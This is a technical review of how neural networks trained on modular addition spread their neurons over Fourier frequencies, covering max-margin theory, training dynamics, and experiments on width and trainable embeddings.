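To give the frequencies different strengths, they replace the one-hot vector with a template, a list of p values that is shifted by a places to represent a. The network must output the template shifted by a + b places. In one experiment with p = 20, the template was the sum of three waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 neurons, exactly six per frequency, learned the frequencies in order from strongest to weakest. The loss depends on the squares of the strengths, so frequency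 1 accounts for 76% of the initial loss, frequency 3 for 19% and frequency 5 for 5%. They estimate that the minimum time before a frequency appears is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so a frequency with half the strength has a minimum wait eight times as long.

A one-hot vector contains every nonzero frequency at the same strength, so the theory predicts no particular order. The random starting weights presumably determine which frequency comes first.

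The process stops when the loss reaches a local minimum or no dormant neurons remain. A narrow network can run out of dormant neurons first, leaving some frequencies unlearned. If the template network had 12 neurons and they joined in groups of six, it would fit frequencies 1 and 3 and miss frequency 5. This follows from the stopping rule, but Kunin and colleagues do not prove it for narrow networks. Their result for modular addition assumes at least 3p neurons, which is enough for six at every frequency. It also assumes that the neurons in each group activate together, whereas their general algorithm activates one neuron at a time.

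Not every neuron in a layer survives training with weight decay. In the networks of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero while a few grew, and the ones that grew had most of their power at one frequency. In a smaller test with p = 7 and 50 neurons, only about half developed a dominant frequency. The limit m/q applies to the surviving neurons, so a wide layer under strong weight decay may support no more frequencies than a much narrower one.

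## The theorem that wide networks use every frequency

A wide squaring layer has enough neurons for every frequency, but training could still fill it with copies of a few. Morwani and colleagues prove that, among sufficiently wide squaring networks of the same total weight size, those with the largest margin use every frequency, which is a reason to expect trained networks to do so too.

### What the theorem states

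The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, squaring neurons and no biases (constants added inside a neuron). The modulus p is an odd prime. The inputs a and b are one-hot vectors, and each neuron has three lists of p weights: u for a, v for b and w for the candidate answers. The logit of candidate c is the sum over all neurons of

(u(a) + v(b))² w(c)

The theorem is about which solution has the largest margin on a dataset of all p² input pairs. It doesn't cover generalisation, because the dataset leaves no new pairs to test.

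Doubling every weight multiplies every logit by eight, because the input weights enter squared and the output weights once. The margin also grows eightfold, but the network's answers don't change, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same total size. The normalised margin is the margin after the weights are scaled to a total size of 1.

The measure of size here is the L2,3 norm. Let r be the ordinary length of a neuron's 3p weights, which is the square root of their summed squares. The norm of a network with m neurons is then

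(r₁³ + r₂³ + … + r_m³)^(1/3)

Edelman and colleagues call this the natural norm for squaring neurons, just as the L2 norm is natural for ReLU neurons. A squaring neuron's output grows with the cube of the length of its weight vector, and a ReLU neuron's with the square, so each norm sums these lengths raised to the matching power.

If m is at least 4(p − 1), the largest possible normalised margin is

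γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

and every network that reaches it has two properties:

- Each neuron has a single frequency. Its three weight lists are cosines of that frequency with equal amplitude, and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases.
- Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies belongs to at least one neuron.

The value of γ* is about 0.017 for p = 7, 0.00046 for p = 71 and 0.00023 for p = 113. The formula does not include the width m, so adding neurons beyond the required number cannot raise the margin further.

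### Why small regularisation leads to large margins

A theorem about the largest margin matters only if training tends to produce large margins. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) connects training to margins by studying a loss made of cross-entropy plus λ times a penalty on the size of the weights. As λ shrinks to zero, the normalised margin of the network with the lowest possible loss approaches the largest value that the architecture allows. The result requires a homogeneous network, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of that factor. Squaring networks without biases are homogeneous, with power three.

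The reason is that cross-entropy loss falls roughly exponentially with the smallest gap once the weights are large, and a weak penalty lets them grow large. At total size s, a squaring network with normalised margin γ has a smallest gap of s³γ, so for large s its loss is roughly proportional to e^(−s³γ). If two networks of the same size have smallest gaps of 10 and 20, their losses are on the order of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Other differences between the networks hardly matter by comparison. The network with the larger normalised margin can also reach any given low loss with smaller weights, so its penalty is smaller.

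### From the network to a single neuron

The margin is hard to analyse directly because it involves two worst cases, the input with the smallest gap and the strongest wrong answer at that input. The strongest wrong answer depends on all the neurons together, so the margin does not split into a contribution from each neuron.

Morwani and colleagues replace both worst cases with averages. They weight all p² inputs equally and, at each input, compare the right answer's logit with the mean logit of the p − 1 wrong answers. This average gap is never smaller than the margin, so any upper bound on it is also an upper bound on the margin. Unlike the margin, the average gap is a sum of contributions from individual neurons.

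Expanding the square turns a neuron's output into three terms: u(a)²w(c), v(b)²w(c) and 2u(a)v(b)w(c). Adding a constant to all of a neuron's output weights shifts every logit equally, so we can assume that w averages to zero. The first two terms then average to zero over all inputs. For a fixed a, for example, the correct answer c takes each of the p possible values once as b varies, so the values of u(a)²w(c) cancel.

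The product term remains. Writing u, v and w as sums of waves and averaging over a and b removes every combination except those in which all three waves have the same frequency. A neuron's contribution to the average gap is

2/((p − 1)p²) · Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over j = 1 to p − 1

where û(j) is the Fourier coefficient of u at index j, a complex number that records the strength and phase of that wave. Indices j and p − j describe the same frequency, and combining them gives

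4/((p − 1)p²) · Σ |û(k)| |v̂(k)| |ŵ(k)| cos(θ_u + θ_v − θ_w), summed over k = 1 to (p − 1)/2

Here θ_u, θ_v and θ_w are the three phases at frequency k. Changing a phase does not change a neuron's length, so the best neuron has θ_w = θ_u + θ_v, which makes every cosine equal to 1. The same rule kept the useful wave aligned across neurons in the nine-wave expansion.

### Why each neuron has one frequency

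A neuron's length fixes its total power, which can be divided among its three weight lists and among the frequencies. Within one frequency, the product of the three lists' strengths is largest when they are equal, and the frequency's contribution is then proportional to its power raised to 3/2.

Because of this exponent, a neuron contributes less when it splits its power between frequencies. Half the power yields only 0.354 of the contribution, so a neuron divided equally between two frequencies contributes 2 × 0.354, or 71%, of what it could with one. An equal split yields 50% with four frequencies and 17% with all 35 frequencies available at p = 71. The best neuron therefore puts all its power into one frequency, and any frequency gives the same result.

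The largest contribution from a neuron of length 1 is γ*, and a neuron of length r can contribute at most r³γ*. In a network with an L2,3 norm of 1, the cubed lengths sum to 1, so the average gap cannot exceed γ*, regardless of the number of neurons or how the length is divided among them. With most other norms, the division would matter.

### Why every frequency appears

The proof so far gives no reason to use more than one frequency, because a network whose neurons all have frequency 1 can also reach an average gap of γ*. The second half of the proof concerns the worst case.

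The average gap equals the margin only if all the gaps are the same size. Morwani and colleagues build a network that meets this condition. It has eight neurons for each frequency, and the neurons' unwanted waves cancel. Each logit is then the sum of all (p − 1)/2 cosines, so all wrong answers have the same logit at every input. The network's margin is therefore γ*, so γ* is the maximum margin.

Any other network that reaches γ* has a smallest gap of γ* and an average gap no larger than γ*, so all its gaps must equal γ*. At every input, then, all wrong answers have the same logit, and the right answer's logit is higher by γ*. Plotted against c, the logits are flat except for one spike at a + b.

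Like a one-hot vector, a spike contains every nonzero frequency at equal strength, while a single-frequency neuron contributes only its own frequency. Morwani and colleagues make this exact by taking a Fourier transform over a, b and c together. The spike has a coefficient of γ*p² at each index (j, j, −j) with j nonzero. A neuron of frequency k contributes to this coefficient only if j is k or p − k, so without a neuron of that frequency, the coefficient would be zero.

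The same calculation shows that each frequency has at least one neuron and that all frequencies are equally represented. All these coefficients have the same value, so the cubed lengths of each frequency's neurons must sum to the same number, 2/(p − 1).

For p = 7, a network with one frequency and clean cancellation reaches 32% of γ*. A network with two frequencies in equal shares reaches 69%, and one with all three reaches 100%. All these networks have the same average gap and differ only in the gap to their closest wrong answers.

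### Sparse neurons and full coverage

In a maximum-margin network, each neuron is as sparse in frequency as it can be, but the network as a whole uses every frequency. Neither property implies the other, so the word "sparse" can mislead here.

A single-frequency network has sparse neurons but doesn't cover every frequency. Morwani and colleagues construct the opposite case, a lookup table made of squaring neurons. Each input pair has its own two neurons, and each of their weight lists has one nonzero entry. Their outputs cancel unless both inputs match, in which case they add 1 to the logit of the right answer. This takes 2p² neurons, or 10,082 at p = 71. The table answers every pair correctly with equal logit gaps and covers every frequency, but each neuron's spectrum is flat. Even with the most favourable scaling of its weights, its normalised margin at p = 71 is only about 17% of γ*.

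Morwani and colleagues also extend the theorem to finite groups, which are sets with a rule for combining two elements, such as permutations carried out one after another. Irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. For groups that meet a certain condition, including the permutations of up to five objects, a maximum-margin network uses every representation except the trivial one. For other groups, each neuron still has a single representation, but the network uses only some of the representations. One frequency per neuron therefore seems to be the more general result, while whether the network uses every frequency depends on the task.

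For modular addition, using every frequency matters because the objective depends on the smallest gap. If training maximised the average gap instead, one frequency would do as well as all of them. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the gaps, so for a given average gap it is lowest when all gaps are equal. At any fixed L2,3 norm, the maximum-margin network has both the largest possible average gap and equal gaps, so no other network with that norm has a lower loss on the full dataset. The global minimiser therefore uses every frequency at any strength of L2,3 penalty, unless the penalty is so strong that the best network has only zero weights. The conclusion here does not need the penalty to approach zero, as it does in the theorem of Wei and colleagues.

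### The experiments with p = 71

Morwani and colleagues trained two networks with 500 neurons each on all 5,041 pairs at p = 71. The theorem requires 280 neurons at this modulus. One network had squaring neurons and an L2,3 penalty, as in the theorem, and the other had ReLU neurons and an ordinary L2 penalty. Both penalties had a coefficient of 10⁻⁴.

By the end of training, each neuron's strongest frequency accounted for almost exactly 100% of the power in its input weights in the squaring network, and typically for about 90% in the ReLU network.

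Both networks used all 35 frequencies, with the neurons spread almost evenly among them, averaging about 14 each. The squaring network's normalised margin rose towards the predicted γ* during training. Edelman and colleagues report that the margin also approached its predicted value in a squaring network with p = 23.

The results match the theorem closely, and the count of frequencies in the squaring network is hard to dispute because the neurons have almost no secondary power. The theorem does not predict the even spread, because it fixes the total of the cubed lengths for each frequency but not the number of neurons that share this total. It also does not predict coverage in the ReLU network, because it assumes squaring.

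Getting this close to the optimum required an unusually aggressive learning rate schedule. The rate started at 0.05 and doubled ten times, to 51.2, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the loss falls. The learning rates over the 40,000 steps have the same sum as about 32 million steps at the starting rate. A network that stops training when its accuracy reaches 100% may be much further from its largest margin.

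The experiments also use only one width at p = 71. They show that a network above the threshold can reach full coverage, but not how K changes as m grows.

### More than two inputs

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* extends the theorem to sums of n numbers modulo p. The neurons raise their summed input to the power n instead of squaring it, and the norm becomes L2,n+1. The sufficient width is

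2^(2n−1) · (p − 1)/2

which for n = 2 is again 4(p − 1). The largest normalised margin is

2 · n! / ((2n + 2)^((n+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((n−1)/2))

and both conclusions carry over: one frequency per neuron, and every frequency present.

The cosine of a₁ + … + a_n − c expands into 2ⁿ products of sines and cosines, and each product takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ neurons. These counts set the threshold width, so every additional input multiplies the number of neurons per frequency by four. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* tests the result for three, four and five inputs, each at exactly the threshold width.

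| Inputs (n) | Modulus (p) | Frequencies available (F) | Neurons per frequency in the construction | Width tested (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 | 48 | 32 | 1,536 |
| 4 | 47 | 23 | 128 | 2,944 |
| 5 | 23 | 11 | 512 | 5,632 |

The networks for three, four and five inputs all used every frequency. In the four-input network, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 23 frequencies.

These networks trained on only half of the possible inputs, so they are evidence that full coverage does not require the full dataset. But this is a mild test of the theorem's assumption of a full dataset, because half of 47⁴ is still about 2.4 million examples, compared with the roughly 3,800 pairs on which Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer. The penalty used in training may also differ from the one in the theorem, because the paper describes the method as stochastic gradient descent but lists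 settings for AdamW, which normally applies ordinary weight decay.

No run used a smaller width, so the tests don't show that coverage fails below the threshold. The paper also notes that its bound may not be the tightest. The fourfold growth depends on the activation too. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a network of sine neurons that adds any fixed number of inputs with only 2p neurons, two for each index from 1 to p.

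### What the theorem leaves open

For two inputs, the theorem's 4(p − 1) neurons are more than necessary. The six-neuron arrangement of Kunin and colleagues follows the same phase rule and cancels all the unwanted waves, so 3(p − 1) neurons can also reach γ*.

Each frequency needs at least six neurons, because cancelling its unwanted waves requires six patterns of values across those neurons to be orthogonal to one another, which is impossible with fewer than six neurons. A layer with fewer than 3(p − 1) neurons therefore cannot reach γ*, and the theorem does not determine which frequencies such a layer's best solution would use. The 24-neuron network of Pearce and colleagues is below this threshold, which is 198 neurons at its modulus of 67.

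Wei and colleagues show that the largest possible margin never falls as a network gets wider. In modular addition, it reaches γ* at width 3(p − 1) and stays there at larger widths. If training always found the maximum-margin network, K would equal (p − 1)/2 at every width of at least 3(p − 1). So if a network has far more than 3(p − 1) neurons but uses only five frequencies, either training did not find the maximum-margin network or the theorem does not apply.

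The theorem does not apply to many of the networks people train. Its proof is specific to the L2,3 norm, whereas weight decay penalises the L2 norm. Mohamadi and colleagues also construct a network that uses every frequency and is designed to keep its largest weight small, but this does not show that networks with fewer frequencies do worse by that measure. The proof also fails when the embedding is trainable, because all neurons share the embedding's weights and the total size of the weights is no longer a sum over separate neurons. In networks with trainable embeddings, McCracken and colleagues still find that the margin, averaged over the dataset, rises with the number of frequencies learned. A preference for large margins therefore cannot by itself explain why those networks learn only a few frequencies.

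The proof relies on a symmetry that is lost when some pairs are missing from the training data. Averages over a and b then no longer eliminate all combinations of mismatched frequencies, and equal weights on the inputs may no longer be the right choice. The result of Wei and colleagues still holds for the pairs in the training set, but the largest-margin network for those pairs could have a different structure.

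Even with full data and the right norm, training may not find the global minimiser, because the loss is not convex in the weights. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds it for infinitely wide two-layer networks. Their proof assumes neurons whose output grows with the square of their weights, so it does not cover neurons with a squaring activation, whose output grows with the cube.

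Morwani and colleagues cite results that, once the loss of a finite-width network is low enough, its weights tend towards a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but need not be the global maximum. A squaring network with six well-arranged neurons at one frequency and all its other neurons at zero is also at a KKT point, because a squaring neuron with zero weights has zero gradient. These results are therefore compatible with few frequencies or many.

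Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, point out that the theorem describes the maximum-margin solution but not when its structure forms. They measured the share of variation in the hidden neurons' activity that depends only on a + b. In a maximum-margin squaring network, this share is 2/5, and the other waves produced by squaring make up the rest. They then trained 20 ReLU networks with 512 neurons at p = 31, using an unconventional optimiser. While accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%, the share rose only from about 0.02 to 0.12. Although 2/5 is not an exact target for ReLU networks, the difference suggests that a network can generalise well while its neurons are still far from the form the theorem describes.

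## Wide trained networks whose neurons spread over all frequencies

The maximum-margin theorem describes the best network of a given weight size but does not establish which network training finds. In experiments, wide one-hidden-layer networks trained on one-hot inputs do have neurons at every frequency, even under training methods that the theorem does not cover. Gromov (2023) wrote down a solution of this kind by hand in *Grokking modular arithmetic* and compared it with trained networks.

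### Explicit weights with random phases

Gromov's network has squaring neurons, separate input weights for a and b, and no biases. Neuron number j has frequency j, and its three weight lists are

cos(2πja/p + φ_a), cos(2πjb/p + φ_b) and cos(2πjc/p + φ_c)

The numbering continues past p, where the frequencies start to repeat. With m = 2p, for example, each frequency has four neurons because j and p − j are the same frequency. The other two neurons have constant weights.

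The phases φ_a and φ_b are random, and φ_c is their sum. The maximum-margin solution has the same phase rule, which makes the useful wave add up across neurons. If m is a multiple of p, the useful waves sum to m/2 at the right answer and to exactly 0 at every other candidate. The other eight waves from the squaring expansion keep random phases and mostly cancel.

Given the strengths of those eight waves, their sum over all m neurons has a typical size of about √m (this report's own estimate). With p = 97, the right answer therefore scores 48.5 with an error of about 10 for 97 neurons, and 194 with an error of about 20 for 388 neurons, so quadrupling the width halves the relative error.

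Accuracy can thus rise with width while K stays the same. Gromov states that a larger width adds redundant copies of each frequency with different phases, not new features. The same weights also work with ReLU, but reaching 100% accuracy then takes more neurons.

Gromov also trained such networks with squared error, using both plain gradient descent and AdamW, an optimiser that includes weight decay. The trained weights were periodic too, and networks with more than (p − 1)/2 neurons had several copies of the waves at different phases. The phases roughly obeyed φ_c = φ_a + φ_b, more closely with AdamW. Trained networks reached high accuracy at smaller widths than networks with random-phase weights, because training adjusts the phases to cancel better than random phases do. The networks also grokked without weight decay, unlike the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

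### Why squared error rewards every frequency

Squared error is lowest when the network outputs exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other candidate. Written as waves, this target is

1/p + (2/p) · [cos(2π(a + b − c)/p) + cos(2π·2(a + b − c)/p) + … + cos(2πF(a + b − c)/p)]

All F waves have the same strength, so each accounts for 1/F of the target's non-constant power. A network with K frequencies leaves at least 1 − K/F of that power unexplained. With 5 of the 56 frequencies at p = 113, this is 51/56, or about 91% (this report's arithmetic).

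A network with only the transformer's five frequencies could still get every answer right. With each frequency at the strength that minimises squared error, it would output about 0.097 for the right answer and at most 0.055 for any wrong one. But 0.097 is far from the target of 1. Larger weights would increase the squared error, because the five waves would then overshoot at other candidates. Only adding the missing frequencies would reduce the error, and each would reduce it by the same amount.

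Cross-entropy is different because it depends on the gaps between logits. A network that already gives the right answer the largest logit can bring the loss close to zero by scaling up the waves it has, without adding any frequencies.

Squared error may therefore partly explain why Mehendale and Chopra's 128-neuron network used nearly every frequency, but it is not necessary for full coverage, since the next set of experiments reached full coverage with cross-entropy.

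### 512 neurons on eleven frequencies

He and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons on all 529 input pairs for p = 23. The network takes one-hot inputs, and a and b share their input weights. They used AdamW with a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and they state in a web article about the work that they used no weight decay.

The trained neurons were spread roughly evenly over all 11 frequencies, with about 46 at each. He et al. call this frequency diversification. The neurons also had nearly equal amplitudes, so no small group dominated the output. Each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, as is usual when a and b share weights.

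Within each frequency, the input phases were spread almost evenly around the circle. He et al. checked this by multiplying the phases by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and averaging their cosines and sines. All the averages were close to zero. They call this property phase symmetry, and it explains how the neurons together produce the right answer.

The strongest wave that a squaring neuron with frequency k and input phase φ adds to the logit of c is cos(2πkc/p + 2φ). This wave is twice as strong as the useful one and does not depend on a + b, so a single neuron predicts the answer poorly. As in the networks of Pearce et al., evenly spread phases cancel this wave and the others that shift with φ. He et al. compare this to a majority vote in which each neuron is biased but the biases differ.

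Adding up all the frequencies gives an exact formula. Suppose that each frequency has N neurons, every neuron has the same strength s, and the unwanted waves cancel. The logit of c is then sN/2 times the following sum:

- −1 for every candidate
- plus p/2 if c = a + b
- plus p/4 if c = 2a, and another p/4 if c = 2b (all mod p)

When a and b differ, the output for the correct answer exceeds the outputs at the two false peaks by sNp/8. When a and b are equal, it exceeds every other output by sNp/2. Since N = 2m/(p − 1), the smaller margin is about sm/4. For a given neuron strength s, this margin grows in proportion to the width m and hardly depends on the modulus p.

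To test how much the phases matter, He and colleagues also confined them to part of the circle in their hand-built 128-neuron networks, while keeping all 11 frequencies. The middle column is this report's own calculation of how much of the strongest unwanted wave remains when the phases fill the given range evenly.

| Range of phases | Share of the unwanted wave that survives | Loss |
|---|---|---|
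| 0° to 72° | 76% | 4.82 |
| 0° to 144° | 23% | 0.0020 |
| 0° to 216° | 16% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0° to 288° | 19% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Full circle | 0% | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Guessing gives a loss of ln 23, about 3.1, so the network with the narrowest range does worse than guessing even though it has every frequency. The loss is also higher at 288° than at 216° because more of the unwanted wave remains at 288°. The number of frequencies alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a network works.

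Phase symmetry also lets the trained network work with several other activation functions. ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x part cancels across evenly spread phases. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU after training with |x|, x², x⁴ and several other functions, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, which have no even part, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers.

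The 128-neuron test changes the phases and frequencies at a single width, so it is not a width ablation. He and colleagues say their findings hold for other moduli if the network is wide enough, but they give no threshold. They add that training can succeed without a large width, and that a large width mainly makes the pattern easier to see.

### How one frequency takes over a neuron

He et al. explain why only one of the frequencies in a neuron's random starting weights survives. They follow each frequency separately early in training, when the weights are small. Their analysis uses squaring neurons and the full dataset.

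For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the amplitude of the input weights, β the amplitude of the output weights and D the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Gradient descent then changes them at approximately these rates:

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

The last equation moves D towards zero, where the phase rule holds. Once D is small, both amplitudes grow, and each makes the other grow faster. The equations for one frequency do not involve any other, so the frequencies do not slow one another down. One frequency gets large much sooner than the rest.

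This growth turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are perfectly aligned, each has α = √2 β, and one starts 10% larger. By the time the larger one has grown a hundredfold, the smaller one has grown only tenfold, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.1 to 11 (this report's own arithmetic). With exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio would have stayed at 1.1.

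Misalignment also matters, because a badly aligned frequency is delayed while its phases turn. He et al. prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins.

The explanation requires the neurons to be independent at this stage. A squaring neuron's output is cubic in its weights, so m neurons with weights of size κ produce logits up to about mκ³. He et al. therefore assume that κ is much smaller than m^(−1/3), which keeps the logits close to zero. A wider network needs smaller starting weights to satisfy this assumption.

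While the logits are that small, minimising cross-entropy is approximately the same as maximising the average gap between the correct answer's logit and the others. The proof of the maximum-margin theorem shows that this average gap is just as large with one frequency as with all of them. The early loss therefore favours a single frequency within each neuron but not different frequencies across neurons, so the variety comes from the starting weights.

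The web article by He and colleagues also explains the even spread as the arrangement that minimises noise in the vote. Their own equations make this explanation unnecessary. In those equations, neurons do not affect one another, so training can't coordinate them to reduce shared noise. Random starting weights favour every frequency equally, so many independent neurons will end up spread out across the frequencies.

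The equations also imply that in squaring networks, neurons whose phases start well aligned grow much faster than the others, just as one frequency outgrows the rest within a neuron. He and colleagues report that this often makes training with squaring unstable, because a few neurons dominate the output and the others stay too small. Such a network could have neurons at every frequency and still depend on only a few frequencies. Their ReLU networks did not have this problem.

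He and colleagues also trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, which produced grokking. By the end of memorisation, each neuron already had a leading frequency and noise at others, and weight decay then removed the noise. They tracked how concentrated each neuron's spectrum was, which doesn't show whether the network as a whole lost any frequencies.

### What the group-composition paper proves

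In June 2026, the same research group extended the analysis to other finite groups in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. The main example for addition combines a remainder modulo 3 with a remainder modulo 5. This is equivalent to addition modulo 15, which has seven frequencies. After training, the 1,024 squaring neurons were spread nearly equally over the seven frequencies, with about 146 at each.

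The training method avoids runaway neurons. The first stage keeps every weight vector at length 1 and changes only its direction, so no neuron can outgrow another. The second stage fixes the directions and trains only each neuron's overall strength.

Two theorems describe the first stage, both for training on every input pair. The first is that each neuron ends up with a single frequency (or a single irreducible representation in other groups) with probability one. The second applies to addition with any odd modulus, in networks where a and b share input weights. If the starting directions are uniformly random, then in the infinite-width limit the surviving frequencies and the phases are uniformly distributed and independent of each other. In this limit, the network also gives the right answer for every pair.

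The distribution is uniform because of symmetry. A random direction contains each frequency with equal strength on average, and the training equations are the same for all frequencies, so each has the same chance of surviving.

Both theorems replace cross-entropy with an approximation that is accurate when the logits are small. The paper proves that training on the true loss stays close to training on the approximation, but only for a limited time, whereas the theorems describe where training ends up. The experiments suggest that this gap does not matter much in practice. The paper leaves training on part of the data as an open problem.

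Non-commutative groups provide further evidence that the starting weights determine the spread. In the group of permutations of four objects, some representations are larger than others. A neuron can reach a better value of the training objective with a small representation, yet *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* finds that more neurons end up with large ones. A large representation has more dimensions, so more of a random starting vector's length lies in it. With a prime modulus greater than 2, all the frequencies are the same size, so a neuron is equally likely to end up with any of them.

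### How many frequencies random draws would cover

If every neuron settles on a frequency independently and all F frequencies are equally likely, the expected number in use follows from the width. A given frequency is missing only if all m neurons settle on others, which has probability (1 − 1/F)^m. The expected number of frequencies in use is therefore

F · (1 − (1 − 1/F)^m)

or 56 · (1 − (55/56)^m) for p = 113.

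This report's own model assumes that each neuron has its own input weights and ends with exactly one frequency, that no neuron affects another's frequency, and that no neuron later shrinks to nothing. The infinite-width theorem supports giving each frequency an equal chance, and the independence between neurons comes from the small-logit approximation.

The table gives the model's results for p = 113. It includes the expected number of frequencies with at least three neurons, because it takes at least three squaring neurons with shared input weights to determine the sum from one frequency.

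| Width (m) | Frequencies with at least one neuron | Frequencies with at least three neurons | Chance that all 56 appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 56 | 35.6 | 4.4 | Practically 0 |
| 128 | 50.4 | 22.5 | Below 0.3% |
| 224 | 55.0 | 42.8 | 35% |
| 448 | 55.98 | 55.3 | 98% |

In a narrow layer, almost every added neuron has a new frequency. As the layer widens, repeats become common and K levels off just below 56. On average, it takes about 258 neurons to get all 56 frequencies.

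The number of frequencies with enough neurons to be useful starts to rise only at much larger widths. At m = 56, counting dominant frequencies would give about 36, but only about four of those would have three or more neurons. A narrow network with this spread might not be able to add at all unless training rearranged its neurons.

The model agrees with the experiments on wide networks, but these experiments are a weak test of it. With 512 neurons and 11 equally likely frequencies, the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible. Even if one frequency were chosen with only a tenth of that equal probability, it would be missing just 1% of the time. The roughly equal numbers of neurons at each frequency are therefore better evidence for equal chances than the presence of every frequency.

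The same is true of the 500-neuron networks that Morwani and colleagues trained at p = 71. Random draws would cover all 35 frequencies almost every time, with about 14 neurons at each, give or take four. Full coverage in those networks is therefore weak evidence that training maximises the margin. The random-draw model also predicts the fairly even spread of neurons across frequencies, which the theorem does not. But it does not explain why the squaring network's margin approached the theoretical maximum, because the margin also depends on the neurons' amplitudes and phases.

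A narrower network tests the model better. Mehendale and Chopra trained a network with 128 neurons and 48 available frequencies. The model predicts that it uses 44.8 frequencies, and they found about 45. The match may be partly luck, because they counted the frequencies needed to reach 99% of the first layer's power, not the dominant frequency of each neuron.

Kunin and colleagues describe group-by-group learning in squaring networks with very small starting weights. With groups of six, 20 neurons would cover three frequencies, compared with 17 if each neuron drew its frequency at random. The counts differ because the random-draw count assumes that every neuron settles on a frequency before any neuron grows large enough to change the error for the others. Both accounts predict full coverage in a wide enough layer, so only experiments on narrow networks can distinguish them. The experiments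 by He and colleagues used a single width, and Gromov compared widths by accuracy, so neither study tests how K grows with m.

The model predicts that the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which has 512 neurons, should use nearly all 56 frequencies, but it uses five. For the 24-neuron network of Pearce and colleagues, the model predicts 17 frequencies, but the network ended with four. Both networks have a trainable embedding, so their neurons do not have the separate input weights that the model assumes.

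## Networks with trainable embeddings that keep to a few frequencies

The networks of Nanda and colleagues and of Pearce and colleagues may use so few frequencies because their embeddings are trainable, but they also differ from the one-hot networks in size, training data and architecture. McCracken and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks with and without an embedding under otherwise similar conditions. They also varied the width at a fixed modulus, so their paper is the most direct test so far of whether K grows with m.

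### Equal widths, with and without an embedding

Every hidden layer in the comparison had 1,024 neurons, and the moduli ranged from 59 to 66. Some networks took one-hot inputs and had one to four hidden layers. Others had a trainable embedding followed by one hidden layer. All trained on 90% of the input pairs, with the same learning rate and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵.

The one-hot networks with one hidden layer learned about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which is nearly all of those available (29 at modulus 59 and 33 at modulus 66). Networks of the same width with a trainable embedding learned only a handful, as did one-hot networks with two or more hidden layers. McCracken and colleagues conclude that the trainable embedding is why earlier researchers found three to seven frequencies in one-hidden-layer models, including Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

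Width cannot explain the drop, because it was the same on both sides of the comparison. It was also ample, since at modulus 59 the max-margin theorem requires 232 neurons in total, and 1,024 neurons would give each of the 29 frequencies about 35.

A trainable embedding doesn't restrict what the network can compute if it has at least as many features as the modulus. The network multiplies the one-hot vector by the embedding matrix and then by the hidden layer's weight matrix, and the product of these two matrices can equal any matrix of input weights. The embeddings in the paper's other experiments at modulus 59 had 128 features, so a network of that kind could represent the same all-frequency solution as the one-hot network, but training does not produce it.

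McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. They ask whether the training dynamics are very different, or whether the network learns something that they and earlier researchers have missed. The question is harder because the deeper one-hot networks also learned few frequencies, even though they had no embedding.

One simple explanation would be that the networks use the factors of the modulus, since six of the eight moduli are composite. At modulus 66, for example, frequency 33 separates even from odd numbers, frequency 22 gives the remainder after division by 3, and frequency 6 gives the remainder after division by 11. Together, these remainders determine the answer. In 5,000 networks trained at modulus 66, McCracken and colleagues found a preference for frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, and frequencies 22 and 33 had fewer neurons than the others.

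But a small K does not require factors. In a separate experiment, they trained networks from 100,000 random seeds at modulus 91, which is 7 × 13, and at modulus 89, which is prime. Each frequency appeared about 10,000 times at both moduli, with no preference for the factors of 91. If each network counts once per frequency, 45 frequencies appearing 10,000 times each in 100,000 networks average only 4.5 per network.

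*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* gives independent evidence that networks without attention concentrate on a few frequencies when they have a learned embedding, though less strongly than transformers do. At modulus 97, the five strongest frequencies held 75.6% of the embedding's power in a ReLU network, 74.7% in a network with GELU (a smoother function similar to ReLU), and 98.5% in the transformer. If the power were spread evenly over all 48 frequencies, the top five would hold about 10%. Each measurement comes from a single seed, and the remaining quarter of the power in the ReLU and GELU networks could be noise or further frequencies that the networks need.

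### From 128 to about 8,200 neurons

To test the effect of width, McCracken and colleagues trained networks at modulus 91 with 128, 512, 2,048 and about 8,200 neurons. They used two batch sizes, 91 input pairs and 5,096 (the entire training set), and updated the weights after each batch.

The results appear under the heading "More overparameterized means less frequencies", meaning that K falls as m grows. In the text below it, the researchers make a weaker claim, that the average number of frequencies shifts with the training settings, in ways they do not fully understand, but remains logarithmic in the modulus at every width. Neither claim supports the idea that wider networks of this kind use more frequencies.

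McCracken and colleagues also note that the frequency counts at modulus 91 agree with ln 91, about 4.5. If each neuron's frequency were chosen independently, 128 neurons would cover about 42 of the 45 frequencies, and the three larger widths would cover all of them. These networks came no closer to using all 45 when their width increased 64-fold.

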